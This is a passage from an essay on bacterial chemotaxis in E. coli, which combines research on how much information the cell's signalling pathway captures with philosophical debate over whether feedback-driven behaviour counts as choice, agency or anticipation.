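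Integral feedback benefits the cell mainly by letting it compare conditions over time. Andrews, Yi and Iglesias (2006), in *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, show that the loop calculates a rate of change while smoothing out rapid noise, and they suggest that exact adaptation follows from this. This is consistent with the formula with L and M. M rises whenever CheA's activity is below its resting level and falls whenever it is above, so M is a running total of the gap. The same mechanism removes the steady background and provides the memory with which the cell compares the present.

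In *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* (2011), Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues describe *E. coli*'s pathway as simple and report that most bacteria have several versions of the pathway's proteins.

### How much information reaches the cell

A fully reliable answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information if both answers were equally likely beforehand. A cell that gained one bit per run could tell before every tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. Mattingly and colleagues found in 2021 that *E. coli* gets far less, usually around a hundredth of a bit per second. An answer to such a question that is right 56 percent of the time carries about a hundredth of a bit.

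They got this figure by comparing CheA's response with its noise. In cells kept at a constant concentration, CheA's activity fluctuated over periods of about ten seconds. These fluctuations were typically nearly six times as large as the drop that a one-second run up the steepest gradient in the study would cause.

They also derived a limit on how fast a cell that swims like *E. coli* can climb a gradient, given how fast it gets information. The limit grows with the square root of the information rate, so quadrupling the rate doubles the limit. In theory, a hundredth of a bit per second is enough for the cell to climb at 6 per cent of its swimming speed. They then compared the limit with the actual drift of cells in four gradients. The figures below, for three of those gradients, are calculated from the lines they fitted to their data.

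| Rise in concentration over a millimetre | Information reaching CheA | Measured climbing speed | Limit set by that information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.002 bits/s | 0.4 µm/s | 0.7 µm/s |
| 22% | 0.009 bits/s | 0.9 µm/s | 1.3 µm/s |
| 49% | 0.035 bits/s | 1.7 µm/s | 2.6 µm/s |

The cells climbed at 66 ± 5 per cent of the limit. Most of the information that reaches CheA must therefore affect the swimming. The limit applies to a typical laboratory cell in open liquid and shallow gradients, and it treats the cell's tumbling behaviour as fixed. A cell that tumbled less often could climb faster under those conditions with the same information, though Mattingly and colleagues note that frequent tumbling may be better in soft agar, where cells have to back out of dead ends.

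### How much information was there to get

The 66 per cent figure doesn't explain why so little information reaches CheA. A long-standing answer, proposed by the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell in 1977, is that the cell is close to the physical limit set by the random arrival of the molecules it detects. At an attractant concentration of one micromolar, about 120,000 molecules reach the receptors each second. Chance alone makes such a count vary by about its square root, 350, or 0.3 per cent. A perfect counter could get some information from the 0.9 per cent rise in concentration during the example's one-second run, but in a gradient a quarter as steep the rise would be smaller than the noise.

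Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, calculated how much information a perfect molecule counter could obtain and measured how far *E. coli* falls short of it. In the shallowest gradients, the cell captures about 1 per cent of the available information. In the steepest gradient they considered, it captures about 10 per cent, but only because the perfect counter gains less and less as the gradient steepens. Nearly all the loss happens inside the cell, where the noise in CheA's activity is much larger than the noise from the arriving molecules. The journal version appeared in January 2026. Kamino (2026), in *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*, summarises it and reports the same shortfall of two orders of magnitude.

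A cell that loses 99 per cent of the information loses a smaller share of its speed. By the square-root rule, ten times as much information would make it about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it at most ten times as fast. Endres reports that when Mattingly and colleagues simulated an ideal cell that used all the information available from the arriving molecules, it drifted only a few times faster than the ordinary one. He would like to see the result tested in more detailed simulations of the cell's biochemistry, because this one relies mainly on information theory.

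Mattingly and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the shortfall. The receptors must work over a huge range of concentrations, and the different types sit together in one array, which weakens the response to any single chemical. Better sensing might use more energy than it would bring in. Biologists have also selected laboratory strains for migrating well in groups, which create steep gradients where a poor sensor is good enough. Measurements on individual cells and on mutants could help distinguish these explanations. If some cells came much closer to the physical limit, the pathway's design could not explain why the others fall short.

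In a second paper, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, Endres (2026) argues that noise does less harm to a cell that runs and tumbles than to one that estimates where the food is. A slime mould cell estimates the direction of the gradient across its body, and an error sends it off at the wrong angle. *E. coli* picks its directions at random, and noise makes some of its runs too long and others too short. In a shallow gradient, these errors cancel out in the average drift. The argument rests on simple models with independent noise, and Endres warns that it may fail in steep gradients. It also assumes that the strength of the cell's response is fixed. This is probably why it doesn't conflict with the ideal cell being faster, since better information would let a cell respond more strongly.

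Climbing speed may also be the wrong measure of success. Endres cites Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola, who argued that *E. coli*'s response maximizes its minimum uptake of attractant across all the concentration patterns it might meet. Such a cell would give up some speed on a steady slope to avoid doing very badly elsewhere.

### What the cell measures

In still water with a steady gradient, any change the receptors register comes from the cell's own swimming. Mattingly and colleagues write the signal as the steepness of the gradient multiplied by the cell's speed up it. The cell therefore measures, with a lot of noise, how its recent movement has changed the concentration around it.

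The cell can't tell from this measurement which direction the food is in, because a run at an angle to a steep gradient can give the same signal as a run straight along a gentler one. It also can't tell whether its own movement caused the change. When Mattingly and colleagues fixed cells in place and changed the liquid around them, CheA still responded.

The measurement does not include the future either. Suppose a cell starts with M equal to L, runs up a gradient for one second to the top, and continues down an equally steep slope on the other side. According to the formula, L stays above M for another 0.9 seconds. The cell keeps tumbling less than usual for about 20 micrometres past the peak, because the last few seconds were good on balance.

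The habit usually works because gradients extend much farther than a single run. In the example, the concentration takes more than a millimetre to double, about 75 times the length of an average run, so the last second of swimming is a good guide to the next. But this regularity depends on the water, and nothing in the cell checks whether it still holds. We can't tell from the chemistry alone whether responding to the recent past in this way amounts to selecting an action for its likely consequences, or whether M counts as a model.

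A cell's movements affect what it senses next. Das and ten Wolde (2026), in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, distinguish two flows of information. One runs from the surroundings to the signal inside the cell, and the other from that signal, through the motors, to what the receptors encounter later. They show mathematically that in shallow gradients these two flows fully determine how well a cell navigates. Receptor sensitivity, for example, affects navigation only through these flows. Their simulations of *E. coli* matched the prediction without any adjustment.

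More information does not always improve navigation. Das and ten Wolde found that when the internal signal acts too strongly on movement, the cell navigates badly even though both information flows are large. In their model of a larger cell that hovers around a peak, such a cell keeps overshooting. The second flow does concern the future, but physicists calculate it, and the cell does not need to.

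### When metabolism does the measuring

The receptors also don't measure whether a substance is useful to the cell. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't digest and ignores others that it digests thoroughly. In 2021, Mattingly and colleagues used an attractant, a modified form of aspartate, that the cell can detect but not use. Most researchers concluded from Adler's work that metabolism builds the receptors and motors but has no influence on where the cell swims from moment to moment.

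*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews later experiments that made this look too simple. Adler had found that *E. coli* was not attracted to glycerol, which it digests, but Igor Zhulin and colleagues later saw cells swim towards glycerol at similar concentrations. *E. coli* swims towards oxygen only if it can use the oxygen. In another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the digestion of one attractant stops the cells from swimming towards it, but not towards the others.

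Egbert and colleagues built a simulation to find out how well metabolism alone could guide a cell's movement. In each simulated cell, one reaction stands in for the whole metabolism. A catalyst turns an energy source and a raw material into more of the catalyst, and without supplies the catalyst runs out. The cell's chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst inside it. The cell has no receptors and nothing like CheA or the methyl groups.

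A cell of this kind seldom tumbles and so wanders widely when it is badly fed and makes little catalyst, but when well fed it makes so much that it tumbles almost constantly and hardly moves. *E. coli* usually does the opposite, tumbling less often as conditions improve. Unlike *E. coli*, this cell responds to how well its metabolism is running, without comparing conditions with those a moment ago. Egbert and colleagues call the strategy selective stopping. In their first experiment, 100 cells spread evenly over a square ended up gathered around the food.

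The other experiments changed what the food could do for the cell:

- When a second food was available everywhere, the cells had enough where they were and no longer gathered around the first.
- When the cells had gathered around two different foods and the experimenters added a chemical that made one of them indigestible, the cells left that food and stayed with the other.
- A poison that interfered with the reaction drove cells away, although they had no receptor for it.
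- A food that the cells could not use at first became attractive only to those that had wandered through a strip containing the substance they needed to digest it.
- With energy in one gradient, raw material in another and a poison in the middle, the cells collected where the combination let the reaction run well, and not where either supply was highest.

A cell that relied only on a receptor for the first food would have kept swimming towards it in all these cases. But Egbert and colleagues chose the constants of the reaction partly to produce these effects, which limits what the experiments prove. They present the model as proof that such a simple mechanism can produce the behaviour, and they don't claim that any real bacterium works this way. They also cite evidence that *E. coli* can still perform chemotaxis after losing most of its usual signalling pathway, so it may have a second mechanism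 that works more like the simulated one.

*Behavioral metabolution*, by the same three researchers, describes this kind of behaviour as an evaluation the cell makes on the spot, even of a compound new to it. A receptor can't do this, since it responds only to the chemicals it binds. But a receptor can guide the cell from a distance, because a trace of attractant too small to feed the cell can still draw it towards more.

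Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared the two kinds of behaviour in another model and found that in certain situations neither kind, in its basic form, could prolong the simulated cells' survival alone. Egbert also found that a simple switch between the two was enough to combine them.

Responding to metabolism lets a cell measure something closer to what matters for its survival, but it still detects only effects that have already begun. If a food fed the reaction at first but left a slow poison behind, the simulated cells would stop in it and stay until the poison had started to reduce their supply of catalyst.

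## When is an action chosen because of its consequences?

A bacterium keeps swimming up a sugar gradient and reaches richer water a second later. Causes come before their effects, so reaching that water can't be what kept it swimming. Likewise, when the driver turns on to the motorway to be home by six, she isn't home yet, and she won't be by then if there has been an accident ahead. Her expectation that the motorway will get her home in time explains the turn, because she has it before she turns. The thin sense of choice doesn't require an expectation, so something else has to connect an action with results that don't exist yet.

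### Wright's answer

The philosopher Larry Wright worked out a general answer in a 1973 paper on functions and a 1976 book, *Teleological Explanations*. He looked at kinds of behaviour and not only at single acts. When foxes dig, they tend to turn up food, and this was already true before a particular fox started on today's hole. On Wright's account, behaviour happens for the sake of a goal if it meets two conditions:

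1. Behaviour of that kind tends to bring the goal about.
2. The behaviour happens because it tends to bring the goal about.

The second condition is the important one. Rain tends to fill reservoirs, but it would fall whether or not it filled them, so it doesn't fall for their sake. But foxes would probably not dig if digging had never turned up food. A fox digs for the sake of food even when today's hole is empty, because one failure doesn't remove the tendency.

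Wright defined a thing's function in much the same way, as whatever it does that explains why it is there. He called this kind of explanation a consequence-etiology ("etiology" means causal history) and noted that natural selection and conscious selection both provide one. His account can therefore apply to a person or a bacterium without settling what, if anything, goes on in its mind.

But Wright's definition also applies to things that don't choose. A heart beats because beating moves blood round the body, which satisfies both conditions. Christopher Boorse, an early critic, imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying poisonous gas and passes out before he can mend it. The leak remains because the escaping gas knocked him out, so Wright's definition seems to give it a function. Neither the heart nor the hose chooses anything. The thin sense of choice also requires that the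 system could have done something else, and that the likely results explain why it did one thing *rather than* the other.

### Four routes from results to actions

Results can shape behaviour in at least four ways. This division is for convenience and is not a standard classification, and much behaviour depends on several of these ways at once. Dennett drew a similar distinction between creatures whose behaviour is purely inherited, those that repeat what has worked, and those that first try out actions in their heads.

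| Route | What would have to change for the behaviour to change | How soon it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral selection | Which individuals leave more descendants | Over generations, and never within one individual |
| Values learned from past outcomes | The results the individual gets when it acts | After it has acted again, often several times |
| Feedback from effects under way | The effects of the present action | During the action, once the effects have begun |
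| A forecast made before acting | What the individual expects from the action, or how much it wants that | Before the next action |

Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets and panes of glass, apparently because they mistake them for water. In their ancestors' environment, surfaces that looked like this usually were water, and females that laid there left more offspring. If the habit depends on ancestral selection alone, a female that loses her eggs on a bonnet learns nothing from it, and the habit will change only if females that avoid cars leave more descendants.

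In bacteria, such a change can be quick, even though no individual cell changes its behaviour. Suppose one cell in a million is a variant that leaves 10 per cent more descendants per generation than the others. The ratio of variants to other cells grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the variants make up half the population after about 145 generations, or about six days if the cells divide every hour. With a 1 per cent advantage, it takes almost 1,400 generations, or about two months.

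An animal that learns from results can change its behaviour within its own lifetime. It might keep a score for each action and, whenever it acts, move that action's score a fifth of the way towards the latest result. An action that has always had a result of 1 will have a score of 1. If the result drops to 0, the score falls to 0.8 after one failure, then to 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, so it takes four failures to fall below half. The animal doesn't have to expect anything, because the score is only a record of how the action has turned out. But it can discover that an action has become worse only by doing it, which is dangerous when a single failure can be fatal.

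Feedback works faster, while the action is still going on. The target-seeking torpedo that Rosenblueth and colleagues described in 1943 turns when its target turns, and *E. coli* tends to cut a run short when the water gets poorer in nutrients. Both can respond only to effects that have already begun. This kind of feedback also doesn't change the goal, so the torpedo will steer just as accurately towards a target that turns out to be a friendly ship.

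A system that can predict the likely results of an action can change the action before starting it. A driver who hears on the radio that the motorway is closed can take the back roads without first sitting in the queue. Farnsworth and Elwood (2023), in *Why it hurts*, reserve free choice for organisms that predict what their options will lead to and evaluate the results, and they argue that only such organisms need to feel pain. Other organisms react by rules of the form "if in state S do X", however complicated the rules. To find the best of several actions, a purely reactive organism would have to try them one after another and compare the results, which Farnsworth and Elwood expect to be inefficient and perhaps dangerous.

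Farnsworth and Elwood also assume that a forecasting organism will take the action with the highest predicted value, but forecasting doesn't require this. An organism that considered its options in turn and took the first one with an acceptable forecast would be satisficing in Simon's strict sense.

### A test from animal psychology

All four routes can satisfy Wright's conditions, but only a forecast concerns the results of the particular action that the animal is about to perform. Psychologists can test for a forecast using a standard that Heyes and Dickinson proposed in 1990 and defended in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They argue that an animal's action warrants an explanation in terms of intention only if experiments show that it comes from a belief that the action causes some outcome, combined with a desire for that outcome.

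A simple formula shows what such experiments have to separate. A rat that forecasts might work out the value of pressing a lever like this:

gain from pressing = (p − q) × u

Here p is the chance of getting sugar if the rat presses the lever, q is the chance of getting it anyway, and u is how much the rat wants sugar at the moment. If p is 0.8, q is 0 and u is 10, the gain is 8, and the rat will press as long as the gain outweighs the effort. A rat that only keeps a score for pressing could also have arrived at 8 by averaging past results. Both rats would press the lever, so nobody could tell them apart by watching.

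An experimenter can tell them apart by changing u. In an outcome-devaluation test, the rat first learns to press a lever for sugar. Then, with no lever present, the experimenter gives it sugar and makes it ill, so that it no longer wants any. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, but pressing it brings nothing. For the rat that forecasts, u is now zero or less, so it should press less from the start. The other rat's score for pressing is still 8, because it hasn't pressed since the sugar lost its value. The experimenter must withhold the sugar in the last stage because a rat that pressed and tasted it could lower its score from that experience. Any rat will eventually give up on a lever that brings nothing, so the experimenter compares the rats made ill with rats that still like sugar. Psychologists call pressing a habit if it continues regardless of the sugar's value.

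Changing p and q tests the belief. On an omission schedule, the animal gets food only if it does not perform the action, so p is 0, q is high and the gain from acting is negative. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small light signalled food and pecked at it whenever it came on. Once pecking began to cancel the food, the light no longer signalled food and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. The food then came back, the light signalled food again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say the cycle often continues indefinitely.

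The critics Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal might fail such a test and still have the relevant belief. Chicks in an experiment by Wayne Hershberger kept approaching a food bowl although approaching was the wrong way to reach it. They still got food about 30 per cent of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. The pigeon's behaviour is hard to explain this way. It started pecking again after trials in which it had got food without pecking, so it was not acting on any record of what pecking led to. It had probably learned something about the light, and pigeons approach signs of food because doing so usually got their ancestors food.

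Rats can pass the test of desire, but experimenters can easily conclude that they don't. Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats and then tested them when thirsty, when sugar solution is worth more to them than dry pellets. The rats changed their behaviour accordingly only if they had already consumed both while thirsty. Without that experience, they apparently hadn't learned what each was worth to a thirsty animal. An experimenter who left out this step would have wrongly concluded that the rats weren't acting for the sake of the outcome. Heyes and Dickinson therefore accept Allen and Bekoff's point that no single experiment is decisive, but they insist that some conditions must lead scientists to give up an intentional explanation. Otherwise, scientists would also have to take seriously an intentional explanation of why sunflowers turn towards the light.

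Allen and Bekoff also object that the test ignores how animals evolved and live. Heyes and Dickinson reply that evolution makes the test necessary. A well-adapted animal will look rational in its natural surroundings whether or not it has any beliefs, so researchers have to observe it where its actions don't have their usual results.

### A thermostat, a bacterium and a rat

A thermostat has a repertoire of two actions, turning the heating on and turning it off. It turns the heating on when the room is cold because this tends to warm the room, which is the result an engineer built it to produce. The engineer forecast that result, while the thermostat itself works by feedback. It fails both parts of the test, since it keeps the house at 20 degrees even if everyone leaves for a month and nobody needs the warmth, and it keeps calling for heat even if the boiler breaks down.

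Jaeger and colleagues don't want thermostats to choose, but the thin definition seems to let them in. An engineer's forecast is one way for the likely results of an action to affect whether it happens, and the definition accepts any way. There are several possible replies:

- One could accept that thermostats choose. This is consistent, but most people would then conclude that the word means very little.
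- Ackoff excluded the thermostat because the triggering event settles what it does. But this would exclude every deterministic system, and it makes chance too important. A thermostat that waited for a random number of seconds before switching would be less predictable without being any more of a chooser.
- One could ask whose goal it is. Warmth matters to the people in the house and not to the thermostat, while food matters to the bacterium because the cell dies without it. This is closest to the view of Jaeger and colleagues. It is a real difference, but it concerns where the goal comes from and not how either system selects an action.
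- One could require the system to have learned or predicted the results for itself. That excludes the ordinary thermostat, but it also excludes the bacterium if the cell has only its inherited habits and feedback.

Selection among its ancestors shaped how *E. coli* swims, and feedback from the last few seconds affects how long each run lasts. Its chemical memory records recent concentrations, not how well runs have turned out, so it isn't a learned value in the sense used here.

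The experiments of Mattingly and colleagues come close to being a test of intention, although nobody designed them as one. The swimming cells climbed towards an attractant they couldn't use, and the fixed cells responded to changes that their own movement hadn't caused. An animal that behaved like this in a psychologist's laboratory would fail both parts of the test. The simulated cells of Egbert and colleagues do better, because they leave a food that has become indigestible. But they leave only once their metabolism has begun to decline, whereas a rat that passes the test presses the lever less before it has tasted the sugar again.

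The rat's behaviour can depend on all four routes. It inherits a liking for sweet things, learns from experience which lever brings sugar, and corrects the movement of its paw as it reaches. If its pressing also changes with the current value of the sugar, it must be combining what it knows about the lever and the sugar. A long-practised press may still be a habit, so the rat can make the same movement because of a forecast at one time and out of habit at another.

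This makes it harder to agree with Jaeger and colleagues that a bacterium adjusting its course differs only in complexity from a person deciding what to do. It doesn't refute them, since they never said that bacteria have beliefs and desires. But a more complex system need not choose its actions because of their consequences. A thermostat with a hundred sensors, for example, would still heat an empty house.

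### Whether to call it choice

People who disagree about whether bacteria make choices mostly agree about how *E. coli* swims. In *Natural Agency* (2017), the philosopher Fermín Fulda blames the disagreement on an assumption he traces to Descartes, that nothing can be an agent without cognition. Anyone who assumes this has to treat bacteria as either automata or thinkers. Fulda thinks they are neither, because they adapt too well to be automata but lack a thinker's open-ended ability to respond to reasons. He calls them agents because they respond to affordances, the things their surroundings allow them to do, and he denies that this requires cognition.

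The best argument for this view starts from how closely behaviour can follow what a goal requires. If a gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah chasing it would have turned left, and if the gazelle had kept straight on, so would the cheetah. This shows what the cheetah is after, even if we know nothing about its brain. But a torpedo can follow its target in the same way. Fulda can correctly answer that bacteria adapt to a far wider range of conditions, but that is a difference of degree with no obvious cutoff.

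Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, also separates agency from the higher mental capacities. He allows a primitive kind of agency in organisms that represent nothing, as long as the whole organism produces the behaviour and the behaviour serves a function for it. This usefully rules out the heart, since only part of an animal produces a heartbeat. But it is hard to say when behaviour belongs to the whole organism. Burge says that it must come from the organism's "central behavioral capacities". Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, considers whether this could mean that a cell's nucleus or a nervous system produces or unifies the behaviour, but a bacterium has neither. Pollon concludes that no observation could refute Burge's account and that it is therefore trivial.

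Pollon proposes instead that the simplest agents move towards the place that is best for them overall, given several features of their surroundings that often compete. He argues that simple organisms such as the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia* do this, although many philosophers have supposed that the simplest behaviour responds to one feature at a time. Experimenters can test his claim by varying two features at once and seeing where the organisms end up. They would have to distinguish seeking the best place from stopping at the first tolerable one, because an organism that did the latter would often end up near the best place too.

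The physiologist Denis Noble holds that organisms need chance to choose. An organism limited to its stored responses would be stuck if none of them solved its problem, but random variation can produce a new one. *Modern physiology vindicates Darwin's dream* (Noble, 2022) describes how the immune system does this. When DNA is first copied, about one letter in 10,000 is wrong, and the cell's corrections reduce this to about one in 10 billion. The immune system relaxes these corrections in the part of the DNA that varies between antibodies. This produces millions of new sequences, and the immune system selects the very few that make a successful antibody.

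*E. coli* swims in a somewhat similar way. Chance provides the directions, and the results influence how long the cell keeps to each. This distinction helps Noble with an obvious objection, which Farnsworth (2018) states in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*: if a random event causes an action, we can't properly attribute the action to the agent it occurred in. The objection is serious if chance makes the selection, but less so if chance only supplies the options. Chance is also unnecessary when the options already exist, as when the driver chooses between two roads home.

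Critics of biological agency think that none of these views gives biologists anything to test. A wound heals through signals between cells, and adding that the organism pursues the goal of healing doesn't predict when healing will fail. Goals are also too easy to attribute. Animals tend reliably towards death, and most stay close to the ground, but nobody wants to call these outcomes their goals. Switching between several ways of behaving isn't special either. *E. coli* switches from digesting glucose to digesting lactose when glucose runs low and lactose is available, but a liquid heated from below can also switch between patterns of circulation, and the critics ask why only the cell's switch should count as a choice.

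Wright's second condition answers part of this. The liquid doesn't circulate in one pattern rather than another because of what the pattern tends to bring about, and animals don't age because ageing leads to death. But for a bacterium, the evidence that the condition holds comes from natural selection, and biologists already call that adaptation. Once they know that chemotaxis is an adaptation and how the feedback works, they can't predict anything further by calling it choice. The critics seem to me right about this. They would be wrong to say the same of the rat, because the claim that it presses *in order to* get sugar and the claim that it presses out of habit predict different behaviour when the sugar loses its value.

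The philosopher Samir Okasha has asked what biologists use the concept of an agent for. In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, Desmond quotes one of his answers, that treating an organism as if it were an agent captures the fact that its traits are adapted to survival and reproduction. Used this way, "the cell chooses the sugar" is a useful shorthand that doesn't specify what the cell itself does.

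Desmond argues that an organism pursuing a single goal may only be carrying out what natural selection has "pre-decided", as a robot lawnmower carries out what its designer decided. An organism makes its own decision when its inherited goals conflict and none of them settles what to do. A gazelle that is feeding when a lion approaches can't both feed and flee. When it does one or the other, it has weighed the two goals, in the sense that the mechanism behind each goal pulled with a certain strength and one prevailed. This kind of weighing doesn't require a mind, so Desmond thinks it might occur in bacteria.

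*E. coli* responds to competing signals. The same type of receptor attracts it to the amino acid serine and repels it from another, leucine, and oxygen can either attract or repel it. How strongly a substance attracts the cell is only loosely related to how well the cell grows on it. Desmond also reports that bacteria pause when signals conflict, which he takes as a sign that the goals are evenly balanced. He leaves open whether natural selection has settled how they resolve the conflict, and says that finding out would require detailed studies of individual cells in precisely controlled surroundings.

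But an inherited rule can cover conflicts between goals. Suppose a cell carries on whenever twice the percentage rise in sugar is greater than three times the percentage rise in poison. If sugar has risen by 6 per cent and poison by 3, 12 is greater than 9 and the cell carries on. If poison has instead risen by 5 per cent, 12 is less than 15 and the cell is more likely to turn. The rule works even for mixtures that none of the cell's ancestors met. It fails only when the two sides are equal, and then random noise would determine what the cell does, which Desmond agrees is not deliberation. Idiosyncratic behaviour in individual cells would not be enough evidence of deliberation either, since noise in their signalling would produce it anyway.

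Desmond argues more ambitiously that no set of commands could cover everything. He cites a mathematical result that some problems about making decisions with incomplete and unreliable information are undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can solve them all. He infers that no algorithm determines how an organism gets from its senses to its behaviour in such conditions. This doesn't follow, because the result concerns finding good plans for every problem of that kind, with no limit on how far ahead the plans run, whereas an organism only has to follow some rule that usually works. The difficulty of finding the best plan is a good reason to expect organisms to satisfice, and a satisficing rule can be very simple.

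### Did evolution do the choosing?

Desmond's comparison with the lawnmower suggests an objection to the idea of bacterial choice. An organism's behaviour can be written as B = f(Γ), where Γ is everything the organism senses and f is the rule that maps Γ to behaviour. If natural selection produced f, the organism only has to apply it. Desmond compares this with a judge who must reduce a sentence by 25 per cent for three mitigating circumstances and by 30 per cent for four. The judge only announces a sentence that the rule-makers decided.

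Taken literally, the objection requires evolution to choose, which it can't do. Unlike the lawmaker, who thought about what each option would lead to, natural selection has no options and no goal. Some cells leave more descendants than others, so their habits become more common. Desmond himself says that talk of natural selection deciding things is entirely metaphorical. So evolution can't have chosen on the cell's behalf, and if anything chooses here, it is the cell.

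Put without metaphor, the cell applies a rule it had no part in making. That isn't enough to rule out choice, because people didn't make the rules by which their brains learn and compare either. The more important question is what the inherited rule leaves the individual to settle. No rat's ancestors ever pressed a lever, so natural selection can't have favoured pressing levers for sugar. It favoured a way of learning what actions lead to, and the rat itself learned what the lever does. If the sugar later makes it ill, it learns that too. Saying that evolution chose the lever press would leave out this learning, which explains why the rat presses this lever today.

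The objection has more force against the bacterium, because natural selection did favour swimming up gradients of aspartate, and the cell inherits a receptor that binds it. Only the timing of its tumbles depends on the individual cell. Two genetically identical cells in the same gradient will tumble at different moments, because they have swum through different water and their signalling is noisy. Ancestry alone therefore can't explain why a particular cell is still running, and a biologist has to look at what that cell has just sensed.

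A bacterium's choice, in the thin sense, therefore involves both the cell and its ancestors. The cell selects between running on and tumbling, but the consequences that explain why it prefers to run on in improving water mostly happened to its ancestors. The cell's own results add only information about the last few seconds, which never includes whether the climb was worth making. In a rat that passes the devaluation test, the same individual selects the action and has learned what it leads to and what that outcome is worth.

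If choosing requires both parts in the same individual, the rat chooses but the bacterium, in chemotaxis, does not. Counting the ancestors' results as well would allow us to say that both choose, but we would then need another reason to exclude the thermostat, such as whose goal it is. It would be much harder to exclude a cell that stopped climbing towards aspartate after aspartate had repeatedly failed to feed it, and that ignored the next gradient from the start.

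## Can a system project consequences without representing them?

The driver relies on a map in her head to get home, but the thin sense of choice doesn't require one. Robert Rosen, whose theory Jaeger and colleagues adopt, did require a predictive model. Others have argued that a system can anticipate without any model, and several mathematicians have tried to prove that anything that acts well enough must have one.

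### Rosen's anticipatory system

Rosen set out his theory in *Anticipatory Systems* (1985). One of his examples is a walker who sees a bear on the path ahead and turns back. He turns back because he foresees what will happen if he goes on, not because the bear has already hurt him.

An anticipatory system contains a model of itself and its surroundings. The model runs ahead of real time, so its present state corresponds to a later state of the system. Parts that Rosen called effectors use the model's prediction to change the system now. According to Jaeger and colleagues, effectors can change which action the system selects or what its senses take in. A walker who expects bears might choose another path, or stay on the same one and listen more carefully.

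Suppose a house loses two degrees an hour when the heating is off, and the radiators take half an hour to warm up. An ordinary thermostat set to 19 degrees switches the heating on at 19, and the house cools to 18 before the radiators warm up. An anticipatory controller subtracts one degree from the current reading to predict the temperature half an hour from now. When the thermometer shows 20, it predicts 19 and switches the heating on, so the house never falls below 19. The subtraction is the model and the switch is the effector. If an open window makes the house lose four degrees an hour, the prediction will be wrong and the house will cool to 18.

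Rosen also held that for one thing to be a model of another, their states must match in such a way that running the model gives the same answer as waiting and looking at the other thing. In the house, subtracting one from the current thermometer reading should give the reading half an hour later, but it doesn't when the window is open.

### An inherited habit as a model

Jaeger and colleagues need a model that a bacterium could have, so they require little of it. The model only has to stand for an organism's "expectations" in some generic way, and an inherited habit is enough. They consider the basic requirement met if some part of the cell changes the cell's present state based on expectations about the future.

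Rosen had already partly made this point. His examples included trees that shed their leaves as the days shorten. Short days do a tree little harm, but in its ancestors' time frost reliably followed them. The tree has a built-in link between shortening days and a response that suits what usually comes next, but nothing in it simulates the coming winter.

In *E. coli*, the obvious candidate for a model is the chemical memory M, the running average of recent concentrations that the cell compares with the current level L. M lags behind L, but an observer can still get a forecast from the two. Suppose L rises steadily by g every second. M moves towards L at a rate of (L − M)/10 per second, so once it is rising as fast as L, this rate must equal g, which gives

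L − M = 10 × g

This is how much L has risen in the last ten seconds. If the rise continues, it is also how much L will rise in the next ten. The quantity that controls the cell's tumbling is therefore equally good as a record and as a forecast, and nothing in the cell treats it as one rather than the other. (Most runs are too short for M to settle like this, so the forecast would be rough in practice.)

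Jaeger and colleagues could reply that natural selection makes the mechanism a forecast, since cells inherited it only because rises tended to continue. That is a reasonable use of "forecast", but a "model" in this sense is a good fit between a habit and the usual state of the water. It doesn't have to contain anything that corresponds to a later state of the world, and that requirement was the distinctive part of Rosen's definition.

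### Can a bacterium be wrong?

Jaeger and colleagues accept that a bacterium's anticipation can go wrong but deny that the bacterium can have a wrong model of the world. Their remarks about learning also conflict. In one passage, they say that every living system can improve a bad model when experience reveals its errors. In a later one, they say that a bacterium cannot learn and can get new models only through natural selection. They may mean that a lineage can correct its model but an individual cell cannot. That still leaves open whether a cell that swims towards something it can't digest is wrong about something or merely unlucky. The answer depends on what makes a state a representation, and philosophers disagree widely about that.

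Ruth Millikan answers by looking at what uses the state. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the cells swim down towards the oxygen-poor mud they need. An experimenter who holds a magnet above them can make them swim up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. For Millikan, the pull of the magnets represents the direction of oxygen-poor water, because swimming that way helped the cell's ancestors only when it led there. The representation is therefore false under the experimenter's magnet. Pollon cites Millikan among the philosophers who find elementary representation, or at least "aboutness", in single-celled organisms. If we apply her account to *E. coli*, a drop in CheA's activity means something like "better ahead", and it is false when the cell has just passed the peak.

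The usual worry is that this account counts too many states as representations. The driver's map shows a bridge that does not exist, and that error explains why she drove there. But the experimenter's magnet turned the bacterium, and that seems to explain everything the cell did. Calling the cell's state false means that its mechanism is working outside the conditions in which it evolved, which a biologist could say without mentioning representation.

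Mark Bickhard objected to relying on history. If one cell had ancestors and chance had assembled a physically identical one, the two would behave identically, yet on Millikan's account only the first would represent anything. Bickhard wanted organisms to be able to detect their own representational errors. On his view, a representation indicates that some interaction will have a certain result inside the organism, and it is false if that result doesn't occur. A swimming *E. coli* comes close to this. If the concentration of attractant stops rising during a run, the cell becomes more likely to tumble, so it responds when an improvement doesn't continue. It can't respond in this way to the fact that the attractant isn't food. Even the tumbling response might not be error detection, since a thermostat also keeps the heating on while the room stays cold, and people don't normally regard that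 as detecting a mistake.

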